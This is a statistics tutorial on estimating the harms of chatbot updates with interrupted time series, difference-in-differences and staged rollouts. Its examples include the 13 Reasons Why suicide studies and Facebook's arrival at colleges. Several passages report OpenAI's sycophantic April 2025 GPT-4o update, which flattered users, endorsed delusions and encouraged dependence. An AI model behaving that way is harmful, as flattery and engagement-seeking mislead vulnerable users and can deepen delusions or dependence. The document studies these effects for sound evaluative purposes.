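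Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. Two AI judges marked biology answers from two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judges' raw marks put it about 12 points behind. Applying one shared correction to both models widened this false gap to 22 points for one judge and 33 for the other. A different method, which used separate hand-labelled answers for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 14 points.

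Sharma and colleagues avoided one source of error by using the same classifier for every month. They checked it against a person's ratings of 50 conversations on seven scales. Its ratings matched the person's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. But a difference of one level can decide whether a conversation counts toward the trend, which includes moderate ratings but not mild ones. A faster model had also filtered out most conversations beforehand, including about 12% of those that the main classifier would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. If that percentage was the same every month, the filter lowered all the rates by the same proportion and didn't change the relative trend.

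Sharma and colleagues report the classifier's accuracy for each scale, but not for each version of Claude. Fifty conversations would be far too few to measure its accuracy for each version. With the error rates in the example, 50 harmless conversations from each version would produce an average of 0.5 false alarms for the old version and 1.25 for the new. With 1,000 from each, the averages would be 10 and 25, usually enough to show that the classifier's false alarm rate differs between the two versions.

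## Interrupted time series

Worrying Claude conversations were already becoming more common before Anthropic released its new models in May 2025, so researchers who compared the months before and after the release would blame the models for a rise that had already begun. An *interrupted time series* instead compares the data after an event with a forecast from the data before it. *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option* (Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues, 2015) calls this arguably the "next best" approach when researchers can't randomise.

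The forecast estimates what would have happened without the update. It already includes steady trends, such as ordinary growth in users, so those trends can't explain a sudden departure from it. But the method can't by itself distinguish the update's effect from that of something else that changed in the same week.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a company receives 100, 105, 110, 115, 120 and 125 reports of harm in six successive weeks. It then updates its model and receives 156 reports in the seventh week.

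| Comparison | Expected reports | Actual reports | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six earlier weeks | 112.5 | 156 | 39% |
| Forecast from the trend | 130 | 156 | 20% |
| Forecast, with users 10% above their own trend | 143 | 156 | 9% |

The first comparison does not account for reports already rising by five a week. Continuing that trend gives a forecast of 130, which reduces the increase to 20%. If the number of users that week was also 10% above its own trend, the company should have expected 130 × 1.1 = 143 reports even with no change in risk. This adjustment uses only the unusual growth in users because the trend in reports already reflects the usual growth.

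The remaining 9% could easily be chance. If people send reports independently of one another, the count in a week with 143 expected reports typically varies by about 12. The forecast could also be off by 10 or so, because six noisy weeks don't determine a line very precisely. With both sources of error, a gap of at least 13 reports would occur about one time in five even if the update had no effect. If there had been no surge in users, the 20% rise would still occur by chance about one time in 25.

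### The segmented model

Researchers usually fit the whole series at once by *segmented regression*, which estimates one line before the event and another after it. For weekly counts of harm, the model is:

**log(expected events) = log(users) + baseline + slope × week + jump × after + change in slope × weeks since the update + season**

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which suits rates because an update is more likely to multiply the risk than to add a fixed number of cases.

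| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| log(users) | The number of people at risk, which turns a model of counts into a model of per-user rates |
| Baseline | The log of the rate at the start of the series |
| Slope × week | The trend before the update; a slope of 0.01 is growth of about 1% a week |
| Jump × after | The immediate change, where "after" is 0 before the update and 1 from then on; a jump of 0.18 is a rate ratio of 1.2 |
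| Change in slope × weeks since the update | Any gradual change, which is zero on the day of the update and builds up from there |
| Season | Patterns that recur every year, such as a rise in spring |

The term for the gradual change has to measure time from the update. The standard tutorial, *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016), originally multiplied the change in slope by the time since the start of the study. A *Corrigendum* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2020) fixed this because it could lead readers to misinterpret the results. Suppose an update in week 100 causes no jump but lowers the slope of log harm by 0.01 per week. The original formula would give an estimated jump of 1.0, which looks like a 2.7-fold rise in harm.

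The tutorial's example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. The data are 59 monthly counts of hospital admissions for heart attacks and similar emergencies, each between 600 and 1,100. Admissions fell by 11% relative to the trend (rate ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 0.93), and adjusting for season hardly changed the estimate.

### Weeks that resemble their neighbours

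Ordinary regression treats each week as independent evidence. But if a newspaper runs a series about chatbot delusions, the number of reported cases may stay high for a month, so that four high weeks reflect one cause. Statisticians call this resemblance between successive observations *autocorrelation*. If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring weeks and halves with each additional week of separation, a year of data estimates the average about as precisely as 17 independent weeks would. An analyst who ignores the correlation will report a confidence interval for that average that is about 40% too narrow.

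Lopez Bernal and colleagues say that season explains most of the autocorrelation in much health data. They recommend checking for any autocorrelation that remains after the model has accounted for season, and using a method that allows for it if necessary. Season may explain less of the autocorrelation in complaints about chatbots, since a viral story can appear in any month.

### Choosing the form of the effect in advance

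An update could cause an immediate jump, a gradual rise, a rise after a delay or a brief spike. Researchers should choose one of these forms before looking at the outcome data, because an analyst who tries several and reports the best one will often mistake noise for an effect. If an analyst tried six forms, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the tests were independent, there would be a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. The real figure would be lower because the tests overlap, but still well above 5%.

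The choice should be based on what researchers know about how the harm happens. For the smoking ban, they expected an immediate drop because the effects of smoke on the heart fade quickly once exposure stops. Lung cancer would have been a poor outcome to measure because it takes years to develop and the delay varies.

For a chatbot update, the likely form of the effect depends on the outcome and on how quickly people adopt the new model. If everyone gets a more flattering version within two days, the share of flattering answers should jump. A change in slope is more plausible for a harm that builds slowly, such as dependence, or for a model that people adopt gradually, as Claude's users did.

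### Two studies of Reddit

In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. They scored the tone of 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners and averaged the scores for each day. Before the release, the tone was getting slightly more positive, by 0.00017 points a day. Afterwards, it became more negative by 0.00033 points a day, with only a small immediate change at the release.

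A change in slope is weaker evidence than a jump, because anything that happens in the following months can affect the slope. Forum members also complained about new safety restrictions in that period. The sampling may have contributed too. Reddit returns at most 1,000 posts per query, so the researchers combined the highest-scoring posts, which could come from any month, with the newest posts, which came from the end of the period, and further posts found through the users. If popular posts are more positive than ordinary ones, the average would fall over time even if the forum's mood never changed.

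A forum's mood has the same weakness as app ratings, since it can get worse when a company corrects a sycophantic model. Many members were upset at losing GPT-4o, but some welcomed GPT-5 as less sycophantic.

Dai and colleagues used a simpler version of the method to study the main ChatGPT forum. Their model had no jumps and allowed the slope to change only on the dates of the twelve releases. They refitted it to 100 random resamples of the posts and kept the dates that it selected in at least half of the resamples. Resampling guards against chance, but not against other causes between releases. If people had started using ChatGPT for therapy in early June 2024 because of a popular video, the model would probably have assigned the change to GPT-4o's release on 13 May.

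They also measured each topic as a share of all posts, which can mislead when the total changes suddenly. In the week after GPT-5's release, people wrote about 700 posts a day, compared with an average of 125 over the three years, and 27% of them were complaints about the change. If posts about therapy rose from 2 a day to 7 that week, their share would fall from 1.6% to 1%.

### *13 Reasons Why* and youth suicide

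The best-documented dispute over this method concerns the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why*, in which a high-school student dies by suicide. Netflix released all 13 episodes on 31 March 2017. As with a model update, millions of people got access at once, and there was no obvious group without access to compare them with. But suicide deaths are a better outcome measure than complaints, because officials register deaths whether or not anyone blames Netflix.

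*Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates* (Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues, 2020) fitted a segmented model to monthly U.S. suicide rates from 2013 to 2017. Among 10- to 17-year-olds, the rate jumped by 29% in April 2017 (95% confidence interval 9% to 53%). A separate forecast from data up to February 2017 suggested 195 extra suicides in this age group between April and December. The rate didn't rise significantly among adults.

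Bridge and colleagues had predicted a larger effect on girls, because the main character is a girl, but found a significant rise only among boys. The suicide rate was also already above the forecast in March, before anyone could watch more than a day of the series. Because Netflix had been showing trailers since 1 March, the researchers tried counting March as before the release, counting it as after, and leaving it out, and got similar results each time. But if something unrelated to the series raised suicides in both March and April, leaving out March would not remove its effect on April.

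The reported interval for the extra deaths, 168 to 222, is also too narrow. It matches the interval for a simple count of 195, but the 195 is the difference between about 1,350 actual deaths and a forecast. Even if the forecast were perfect, chance variation in the actual deaths would widen the interval to roughly 123 to 267.

*Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States With the Release* (Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues, 2019) analysed suicides among 10- to 19-year-olds, using a longer series that began in 1999. The model predicted each month's deaths from recent months and the same season in earlier years. There were 94 more deaths than expected from April to June, an increase of 13% (5.5% to 21%). The increase was 22% among girls and 12% among boys. The two teams used the same national records and both found an increase, but they disagreed about its size and whether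 it included girls.

### How the treatment of trend changed the answer

Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide following release*, pointed out that youth suicide had been rising for years, and that among males aged 15 to 19 it rose by 20% from 2016 to 2017. Romer thought this increase was too large to blame on one television series, and that the forecast had missed it by predicting a nearly flat trend.

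The estimated excess can depend heavily on the shape assumed for the trend. Suppose a country has 100, 102, 106, 112 and 120 deaths in successive years, and then 130. A straight line fitted to the first five years predicts 123 deaths in the sixth, which leaves an excess of 7, but a curve that follows the acceleration predicts exactly 130, which leaves none.

Romer removed a curved trend and the autocorrelation from the boys' monthly rates. The rise in April remained, but it was no larger than the rise in March, and there was no significant increase over the three months after the release. For girls, Romer found a small rise in April that could have been due to chance.

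But Romer fitted the curve to all 60 months, including the nine after the release. If the series had caused extra deaths through the rest of 2017, those deaths would have bent the end of the curve upwards, and removing the curve would have removed part of the effect. Bridge and colleagues based their forecast only on data from before the release, so they attributed any later acceleration in the trend to the series. We can't tell from the data which approach is right, because a lasting effect and an accelerating trend look much the same over nine months.

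| Analysis | Treatment of trend | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge and colleagues, regression | Steady growth, with a possible break at the release | 29% jump in April |
| Bridge and colleagues, forecast | Level, trend and season projected from earlier data | 195 extra deaths by December |
| Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues | Prediction from recent months and earlier years | 13% increase from April to June |
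| Romer | Curve fitted to the whole period | Boys' rise in April no larger than in March |

Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Comment*, replied that both of their methods accounted for trend and season, and that Romer had reproduced the April increase in boys. They added that the trailers could explain the March increase, and that a boy in the series also attempts suicide. Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"*, answered that their forecasting method could project only a straight trend. Romer also cited a study in which Google searches about suicide didn't noticeably increase until 6 April, which makes it unlikely that the trailers had a large effect in March.

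Romer later obtained weekly data for 2013 to 2018. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Seasonal changes in adolescent suicide explain controversial 13 Reasons Why findings* reports that adolescent suicides rise every spring and drop during the summer holidays, and that the show's apparent effect disappeared after he adjusted for season and other factors. Bridge and colleagues had already adjusted for season, so season alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues contested the weekly analysis in *Letter to the Editor Re* (2024), and Romer defended it in a *Letter to the Editor* (2023).

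A claim about a chatbot update should not depend on one choice of trend, because experts can disagree for years even about a series with one release date and complete death records. Researchers should report how the estimate changes when they model the trend as a straight line or a curve, and when they use a shorter history.

### Four days in April 2025

Weekly or monthly data would dilute the effect of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which lasted only about four days for most people. If the update raised the rate of some harm by 50% on each of those days, daily data would show the full increase. Weekly data running from Monday to Sunday would show an increase of about 21% in the first week and 7% in the second, and the total for April would rise by less than 7%.

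People use chatbots differently at weekends, so an analyst should compare the four days, which ran from Friday to Monday, with other Friday-to-Monday stretches. The weekend just before the update is a poor baseline because it was Easter. The analyst can also run the same analysis on every Friday-to-Monday stretch in the previous year, when there was no such update. If the jump in late April is larger than all 52 others, chance is an unlikely explanation.

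The outcome also has to change within days of the update. The share of answers that endorse a user's delusion would change as soon as the model did, and the time people spend chatting at night might change soon after. Hospital admissions for psychosis could come weeks later, when the version was no longer in use.

### The rollback as a second test

When OpenAI withdrew the update, it created a second break in the series. Lopez Bernal and colleagues list withdrawal as a way to strengthen the method, because few other causes would start with the update and stop when it was removed. Publicity is particularly easy to distinguish from the update's effect, since journalists were still starting to cover the problem on 30 April, after the rollback.

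| Possible cause | 25–28 April | After the rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Update with an immediate effect | Harm jumps | Harm falls back |
| Update with a delayed effect | Little change | Harm rises, then falls |
| Steady growth in users | Trend continues | Trend continues |
| Publicity | Reports begin to rise | Reports rise further |

A delayed effect of the update and publicity about it would produce similar patterns, which is another reason to use outcomes that respond quickly. The update could still have caused harm even if outcomes didn't improve after it was rolled back, because someone who became convinced in four days that they were a prophet wouldn't necessarily stop believing it when the update was removed.

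Rollbacks have a further problem when a company bases them on complaints. If complaints are unusually high one week by chance, they will probably fall the next week whatever the company does. An analyst who studied many such rollbacks would therefore find that harm tended to fall afterwards, even if none of the withdrawn versions was dangerous. OpenAI had better reasons to act in April 2025, since anyone could see that the model's answers had changed.

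### Adding an unaffected series

A rival chatbot can serve as a control here, as it could for hospital records, but researchers first compare each series with its own forecast. If reports about the updated chatbot are 20% above their forecast and reports about the rival are 12% above theirs, dividing 1.20 by 1.12 leaves an increase of about 7%. Instead of a single rival, researchers can use a weighted group of products or a negative control outcome within the updated chatbot.

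A control series only helps if it would have followed a similar path to the outcome series without the event. Bridge and colleagues used homicide as the control, and it barely changed among 10- to 17-year-olds when the Netflix show came out (rate ratio 1.01). That makes a general rise in violent death unlikely. But the dispute was about a trend in youth suicide, and homicide rates can't show whether that trend was accelerating.

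Suicide among 18- to 29-year-olds is a closer comparison. The rate in this age group rose by 7% in April 2017, which could be due to chance. Dividing the teenagers' ratio of 1.29 by 1.07 gives 1.21, with a confidence interval from about 0.99 to 1.46, so the evidence for an effect becomes borderline. However, young adults also watched the show, so this comparison may remove some of its effect along with the shared trend.

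### Why adjusting for news can hide harm

Some articles appear only after an update has hurt people, so adding the weekly number of articles to the statistical model can remove real harm from the estimated effect, along with the surge in reports that the articles prompted.

Suppose a company gets 100 reports a week and no press coverage. After an update, it gets 150 reports and 50 news articles a week. The update caused 30 of the extra reports, and the articles prompted the other 20. Because the update and the articles came at the same time, the time series model can't separate their effects and may attribute all 50 extra reports to the articles, which would make the update appear harmless.

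Coverage unrelated to a new version, such as a documentary about old cases, gives a better estimate of the effect of news. If such coverage typically brings 0.4 reports per article, the 50 articles account for 20 reports and leave the correct 30. This assumes that people respond to both kinds of coverage in the same way.

Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues used publicity differently, counting posts about the series on Twitter and Instagram to estimate when people were watching it, because Netflix didn't publish viewing figures. Of the Twitter users who mentioned it between April and June, 84% first did so in April. Adjusting for those posts would have removed much of the effect the researchers were trying to measure. Similarly, in April 2025 people posted more screenshots of ChatGPT's flattery when the model was more flattering.

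### When several changes arrive together

Paying users got cross-chat memory only two weeks before the sycophantic update, so a model of their data needs a separate jump for each change. If memory deepened delusions gradually, its effect could still have been growing when the update was released, and the estimated jump for the update might include some of memory's effect.

Free accounts avoid this problem because they didn't get even a lighter form of the new memory until June, so a jump among free users on 25 April could not have come from that feature. If the jump was larger among paying users, memory may have made the update worse, although paying users probably also use ChatGPT more.

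OpenAI's update included changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. An interrupted time series can estimate their combined effect but can't separate them, whichever users are studied. Finding the responsible change would take experiments with versions of the model that differ in only one respect.

### The data this method needs

An interrupted time series first requires a long history of data from before the update. With only one year of data, an analyst can't distinguish a rise that happens every spring from a trend that steepened that spring. More history usually gives more precise estimates, but old data can mislead if the trend has since changed. This problem is a serious limitation when analyzing ChatGPT, because GPT-4o changed repeatedly in the year before the April update.

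The analyst also needs the exact date of every change, and preferably the share of users who had each version on each day. Outsiders who don't know when a company updated its model might use the day complaints jumped as the update date. They would then always find a jump at the supposed update, because they chose the date by looking for one.

The definition of harm and the method of detecting it have to stay the same throughout the series, or detection bias could create a jump in measured harm.

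Finally, the analyst needs daily or weekly user counts. OpenAI's occasional announcements don't show when the new users arrived. ChatGPT grew by a quarter between its February and March 2025 figures, so drawing a straight line between them could easily make a given week's count wrong by 10%. In the worked forecast, an error of that size was larger than the effect that remained.

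## Staged rollouts

A forecast from past data can't account for a news story that breaks in the same week as an update. Users who don't have the update yet are a better guide, because they see the same news. A company creates such a group whenever it uses a *staged rollout*, releasing the update to some users before others.

### How companies decide who goes first

Companies release software in stages mainly to limit the damage if a new version is faulty. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) reports that Apple's App Store, for example, lets developers spread an app update over seven days on a fixed schedule. It adds that companies typically choose the users for each stage at random. *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* (2021) describes a common pattern in which small early stages catch bugs and a later stage gives the new version to half of the users. An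 even split allows the most precise estimate of the new version's effect.

When a company randomly chooses which users get an update first, the rollout is an experiment, even if the company only wanted to catch bugs. The users who get the update first differ only by chance from those who wait. An analyst can compare the two groups years later, as long as the company kept a record of who was assigned to which version and when.

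Chatbot companies also release updates in ways that aren't random. In October 2026, OpenAI began giving GPT-6 to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers one day before users on its free and Go plans, according to News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026). The two groups also got different models, GPT-6 Sol for the first and GPT-6 Luna for the second. Two months earlier, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), the company changed the models for paying and free users on the same day, so neither group could serve as a control. Releasing an update by country has similar problems, because one country may have a holiday or exam season that another doesn't.

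Sometimes users choose which model they use. The release note *GPT-6.1 Terra in ChatGPT Work, Codex, and the API* (2026) states that the model would reach accounts gradually, and that users could then select it from a list. Even if accounts got access in random order, the people who selected the model may differ from those who didn't. For example, the last GPT-4o users, who valued its conversational warmth according to Neowin's *OpenAI to retire legacy GPT AI models on ChatGPT despite expecting backlash*, may well be lonelier than average.

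Outsiders often can't tell which kind of rollout a company is using. In October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced that a feature for hiding selected conversations was "rolling out gradually" to users on four plans, but did not describe how the company decided who got it first.

### Comparing people by assigned version

Random assignment only helps if the analyst compares everyone assigned to the new version with everyone assigned to the old one. Comparing people by the version they actually used can make a harmless update look harmful.

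Suppose a company assigns 100,000 users to the new version of a chatbot and 100,000 to the old one, and lets people in the new-version group switch back. In each group, 10,000 people discuss personal crises with the chatbot, and an automated classifier flags 30 of them for worrying conversations. It also flags 36 of the other 90,000. The update doesn't change how many people discuss crises or are flagged. But in the new-version group, half of the 90,000 people who don't discuss crises find the new version too chatty and switch back.

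| Comparison | New version | Old version |
|---|---|---|
| By assigned version | 66 of 100,000 (6.6 per 10,000) | 66 of 100,000 (6.6 per 10,000) |
| By version used | 48 of 55,000 (8.7 per 10,000) | 84 of 145,000 (5.8 per 10,000) |

The second comparison gives a rate ratio of 1.5 because the people who kept the new version were at higher risk to begin with. Medical researchers call the first comparison an *intention-to-treat* analysis.

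Comparing users by assigned group understates an update's effect when some of them switch back. If only 55% of the people assigned to a harmful update keep it, and the assigned groups differ by 0.6 flagged users per 10,000, the effect on those who kept it is about 0.6 ÷ 0.55 = 1.1 per 10,000. This correction assumes that the people who switched back did so before the update could affect them.

The analyst should also compare the groups separately at each stage. Suppose 10% of users have the new version in the first week and 50% in the second, and a news story in the second week raises everyone's rate from 7 to 9. Pooling the two weeks gives a rate of 8.7 for the new version and 7.7 for the old one, although both had the same rate in each week, because most use of the new version falls in the second week. Teams also sometimes change a feature between the early stages, so people in different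 stages may not have had the same version.

### Difference-in-differences

If the company didn't choose the groups at random, the groups may have had different rates of harm before the update. *Difference-in-differences* allows for this by comparing how much each group's rate changed.

The early group's rate changes for two reasons. Some causes, such as news and the time of year, affect everyone, and the update affects only the people who have it. The late group's rate changes only because of the shared causes. Subtracting one change from the other therefore leaves the effect of the update:

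**(shared change + effect of the update) − shared change = effect of the update**

In this example, a news story about chatbots and mental health breaks just after the early group gets an update.

| Flagged users per 10,000 | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early group (has the update) | 7.0 | 9.1 | +2.1 |
| Late group (still waiting) | 7.0 | 8.4 | +1.4 |
| Difference | 0.0 | 0.7 | **+0.7** |

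The early group's rate rose by 2.1 flagged users, and the late group's rose by 1.4 without the update, so the update's estimated effect is 0.7. The early group would have reached 8.4 without the update, which makes the rate ratio 9.1 ÷ 8.4 = 1.08. An analyst who looked only at the early group would attribute the whole increase of 2.1 to the update and get a ratio of 1.3.

If the company had assigned the groups at random, the analyst could subtract 8.4 from 9.1. Using the earlier rates as well would mainly remove chance differences. Without random assignment, the method depends on *parallel trends*, the assumption that both groups' rates would have changed by the same amount without the update. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, call this assumption "fundamentally untestable", because nobody can see what the early group would have done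 without the update. Analysts can check whether the groups' rates changed similarly in earlier months. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but something other than the update could still have affected the groups differently in the week of the release.

If the groups start at different levels, "changed alike" can also mean either changed by the same proportion or changed by the same amount. Suppose the update is harmless, and the early group starts at 10 flagged users per 10,000 and the late group at 5. If the news raises both rates by a fifth, to 12 and 6, difference-in-differences wrongly finds 1 extra flagged user per 10,000, while dividing the two ratios (1.2 ÷ 1.2) correctly shows no effect. If the news instead adds one flagged user per 10,000 to each group, subtraction is right, and dividing the ratios (1.1 ÷ 1.2) makes the update look protective. An analyst can avoid this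 choice by finding groups with similar starting rates.

### When the groups stop being comparable

A news story that names the new version can affect the early group more than the late group. People who have that version may test it by claiming to be prophets, and the classifier may flag them. If the story raises the early group's rate by 1.9 and the late group's by 1.4, then the story accounts for 0.5 of the estimated 0.7 and the update for only 0.2. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the groups become different only after the story appears. The problem is smaller if users can't tell which version they have, but a version as effusive as the one from April 2025 is easy to recognise.

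Some people in the late group may also open another account, or pay for a subscription, to get the new version early. If a fifth of the late group does this, and the update affects them like everyone else, the estimate shrinks from 0.7 to 0.56. The bias is more serious if these people are at unusually high risk and the company counts them under their new accounts, because moving them lowers the late group's rate and raises the early group's. The company can limit this problem by linking each person's accounts and keeping everyone in their original group.

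Updates can affect people who never get them. Someone with the new version might post its messages about a cosmic mission in a forum, where a user of the old version reads and believes them. Both groups' rates of harm then rise, so the comparison understates the harm the update caused. Li and colleagues' method, like most analyses of such tests, assumes that this doesn't happen.

Paying users who get an update first may follow a different trend from free users. For example, only paying users had cross-chat memory for two weeks before the sycophantic update reached both groups, and OpenAI could compare how the groups changed over those weeks. But if a larger share of paying users are students, their use might change as exams approach, whether or not they have memory.

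The rollback a few days later allows a more convincing comparison. Free users got the earlier version back first, so for part of Tuesday 29 April, subscribers still had the sycophantic one. If subscribers got more flattering answers than free users during that time, and the gap closed once they had the earlier version back too, differences between the two groups would be an unlikely explanation. The gap might be small, because OpenAI had already changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery.

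### When groups get the update at different dates

Many rollouts have several stages. Researchers have usually analysed data from staged rollouts with a *two-way fixed effects* regression, which gives each group its own starting level and each week a change shared by all groups, then estimates a single effect for the update. *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2018) showed that this estimate is a weighted average of every possible comparison between two groups over two periods. In some of those comparisons, the controls are people who already have the update. If the update's effect on them is still growing, the regression subtracts that growth as though it were a shared trend.

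This can go badly wrong. Suppose two groups of equal size each start with 7 flagged users per 10,000, and only the update changes that rate. The update adds 1 flagged user per 10,000 in its first week and 3 in its second, as might happen with dependence.

| Group | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (update in week 2) | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Late (update in week 3) | 7 | 7 | 8 |

From week 1 to week 2, the early group rises by 1 and the late group doesn't change, which gives a correct estimate of 1. From week 2 to week 3, the late group gets the update and rises by 1. But the early group, which now serves as the control, rises by 2, so this comparison gives −1. The regression weights the two comparisons equally, so its estimate is zero. The update actually raised the rate in every week that either group had it, by an average of 1.7.

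Callaway and Sant'Anna's remedy is to estimate a separate effect for each group at each date, using only people without the update as controls:

**effect = group's change since just before its update − change over the same period among people without the update**

The analyst then averages these effects. The controls can be people who never get the update or people who haven't got it yet. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) uses the second kind to study software projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor at different dates. In the example above, this method gives the correct effect of 1 for week 2 but no estimate for week 3, because everyone has the update by then. If a third group of the same size never gets the update and stays at 7, the method recovers all three effects (1, 3 and 1) and their average of 1.7. The old regression's estimate would still be too low, at 1.0.

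The error has affected research on suicide. Goodman-Bacon reanalysed a study of American states that began to allow divorce without both spouses' consent. The standard regression estimated that these laws led to about 3 fewer suicides per million women. It underestimated the average effect, which was closer to 5 fewer, because the effect changed over time.

Two reanalyses tested how often the choice of method changes the result. *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?* (Hull, 2026) used AI agents to rerun 1,430 analyses from 116 economics papers. Switching to one of two newer methods reversed the sign of 12% to 15% of the estimates. Most of those reversals could be noise, since only 3% to 4% of comparisons had opposite signs and a statistically significant difference. *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (Proserpio,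 2026) applied the same test to 40 papers from business journals, which often publish studies of product launches and decisions by online platforms. In those papers, 18% to 25% of the estimates changed sign, and 7% to 10% changed sign with a statistically significant difference. Reversals were more common in studies where every group eventually got the treatment, as usually happens with chatbot updates.

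### Facebook's spread across American colleges

Facebook opened to Harvard students in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. In between, it admitted one college after another, and new users needed an email address from a college that already had access. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used this staged release to estimate the site's effect on students.

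Braghieri and colleagues combined the dates when Facebook became available at each college with more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of college students' health between 2000 and 2008. The survey didn't ask who used Facebook, so they compared students by whether their college had access. This is like comparing users by the version they were assigned, and it avoids the problem that depressed students may use social media more. The comparison also includes any effect on students who never joined but whose friends did.

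After Facebook arrived at a college, an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations relative to the change at other colleges (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.15). Braghieri and colleagues calculate that this is equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%. The estimate comes from the standard regression, so it may be too low if the harm grew with time. The estimated effect grew over time under four newer methods but was fairly flat under the standard regression. However, the newer methods could be used to estimate the effect for only two periods, because after that no colleges without Facebook were left to compare.

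Students might just have become more willing to admit to mental illness, a kind of reporting wave. If so, we would expect them to have skipped fewer mental health questions and perhaps to have reported more drug use or sexual assault. Braghieri and colleagues found neither change.

The more serious objection is that the colleges that got Facebook first differed from those that got it later. In *thefacebook and mental health trends* (Eckles, 2023), Dean Eckles, who had previously worked for Facebook and Twitter, points out that the company began with elite universities and reached community colleges much later. Students at the first colleges already had worse mental health, by about as much as the estimated effect. The study he criticizes assumes that, without Facebook, their mental health would have changed by the same amount as that of community college students. Eckles doubts this because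 the two groups started from such different levels.

The estimate also stops being statistically significant if the analysis leaves out either the first group of colleges or the last. Without the first group, it falls to 0.059, with a confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.14. Eckles acknowledges that the fall could be due to chance. Braghieri and colleagues replied that leaving out the first group could make the effect look too small, because students in that group had used Facebook longest and some of them may have been more vulnerable. Eckles answered that if those students were at higher risk from the start, there was even more reason to doubt parallel trends.

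Two other results support the original finding. The groups' mental health showed no sign of diverging before Facebook arrived, although the estimates were too imprecise to exclude a modest difference in trend. Braghieri and colleagues also compared students at the same college, in the same survey, who had been able to use Facebook for different lengths of time. In early 2006, for example, a first-year student at Harvard had had access for one full semester and a final-year student for more than three. Students with longer access had worse mental health. This comparison doesn't assume that elite universities and community colleges would have followed the same trend, only that the gap between newer and older students would have been similar across colleges and years without Facebook. The study makes it fairly likely that early Facebook did some harm, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

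A study that compared ChatGPT's paying and free users would face Eckles's objection too. A company can avoid that objection by choosing the early users at random, which Facebook didn't do.

### OpenAI's test before the April 2025 launch

Before OpenAI released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, it ran an *A/B test*, which compares versions by giving them to different users at the same time. Engineers had made many candidate versions, and the company tested the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the answers of a version called HH internally and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that it flattered users and was too eager to keep them talking.

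The problem was what OpenAI measured. A flattering model can do well on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. People may return to a chatbot every day because it is useful or because they are becoming dependent on it, and a count of returning users can't distinguish the two. There is no sign that OpenAI assigned users badly, and a larger test with the same measures would only have estimated HH's popularity more precisely. OpenAI later wrote that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to reveal the sycophancy in enough detail.

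If OpenAI still has the conversations and the list of who got HH, it could reanalyse the test with better measures, such as how often each version endorsed a delusion or how many people talked to it through the night. The test included few users, so OpenAI could learn little from it about psychosis or suicide.

Some companies use software to set how quickly a release expands, which makes the choice of measure even more important. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) compares rules based on elapsed time, statistical power and risk. Li and colleagues' algorithm takes a limit on the total damage the test may do and gives the new version to as many people as possible while keeping the chance of exceeding that limit low. If damage had been measured as a fall in user approval, such an algorithm would probably have released HH faster.

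### Short rollouts and slow harms

Even with the right measure, a staged rollout can't reveal a harm that takes longer to develop than the rollout lasts. OpenAI released the April 2025 update to everyone within two days, and GPT-6 reached some plans only a day before others. A comparison over a day or two can detect a change in the chatbot's answers, but not a psychosis that develops over three weeks of bad sleep.

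For example, suppose an update causes no crises in a person's first two weeks of use and 1 extra crisis per million users in each week after that. The company gives it to half of its users immediately and to the other half a week later. During that week, the two halves have the same rate of crises. Afterwards, the first half is always one week ahead, so its cumulative total is never more than 1 crisis per million above the other half's. After twelve weeks, the update has caused 10 crises per million in the first half and 9 in the second. An analyst who compared the two would estimate the harm to the first half at 1 crisis per million instead of 10.

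The comparison is better if the company waits longer between stages. But when the new version is an improvement, waiting delays its benefits, and Li and colleagues note that these losses add up quickly for companies that release thousands of features a year.

### Keeping some people on the old version

A company can instead release the update to almost everyone and keep a small, randomly chosen *holdout group* on the old version for several months. This group serves as a control, which is missing once everyone has the update. Publicity, seasons and changes elsewhere in the product would affect both groups, so comparing them would separate the update's effects from these other influences without relying on a forecast.

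The main ethical objection is that the company would knowingly leave some people with a worse product. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest update had greatly reduced the number of bad answers to people in distress. If it had withheld that update from a random 1% of users, some suicidal people would have received answers that the company believed were worse, and most of them would never have known they were in a study.

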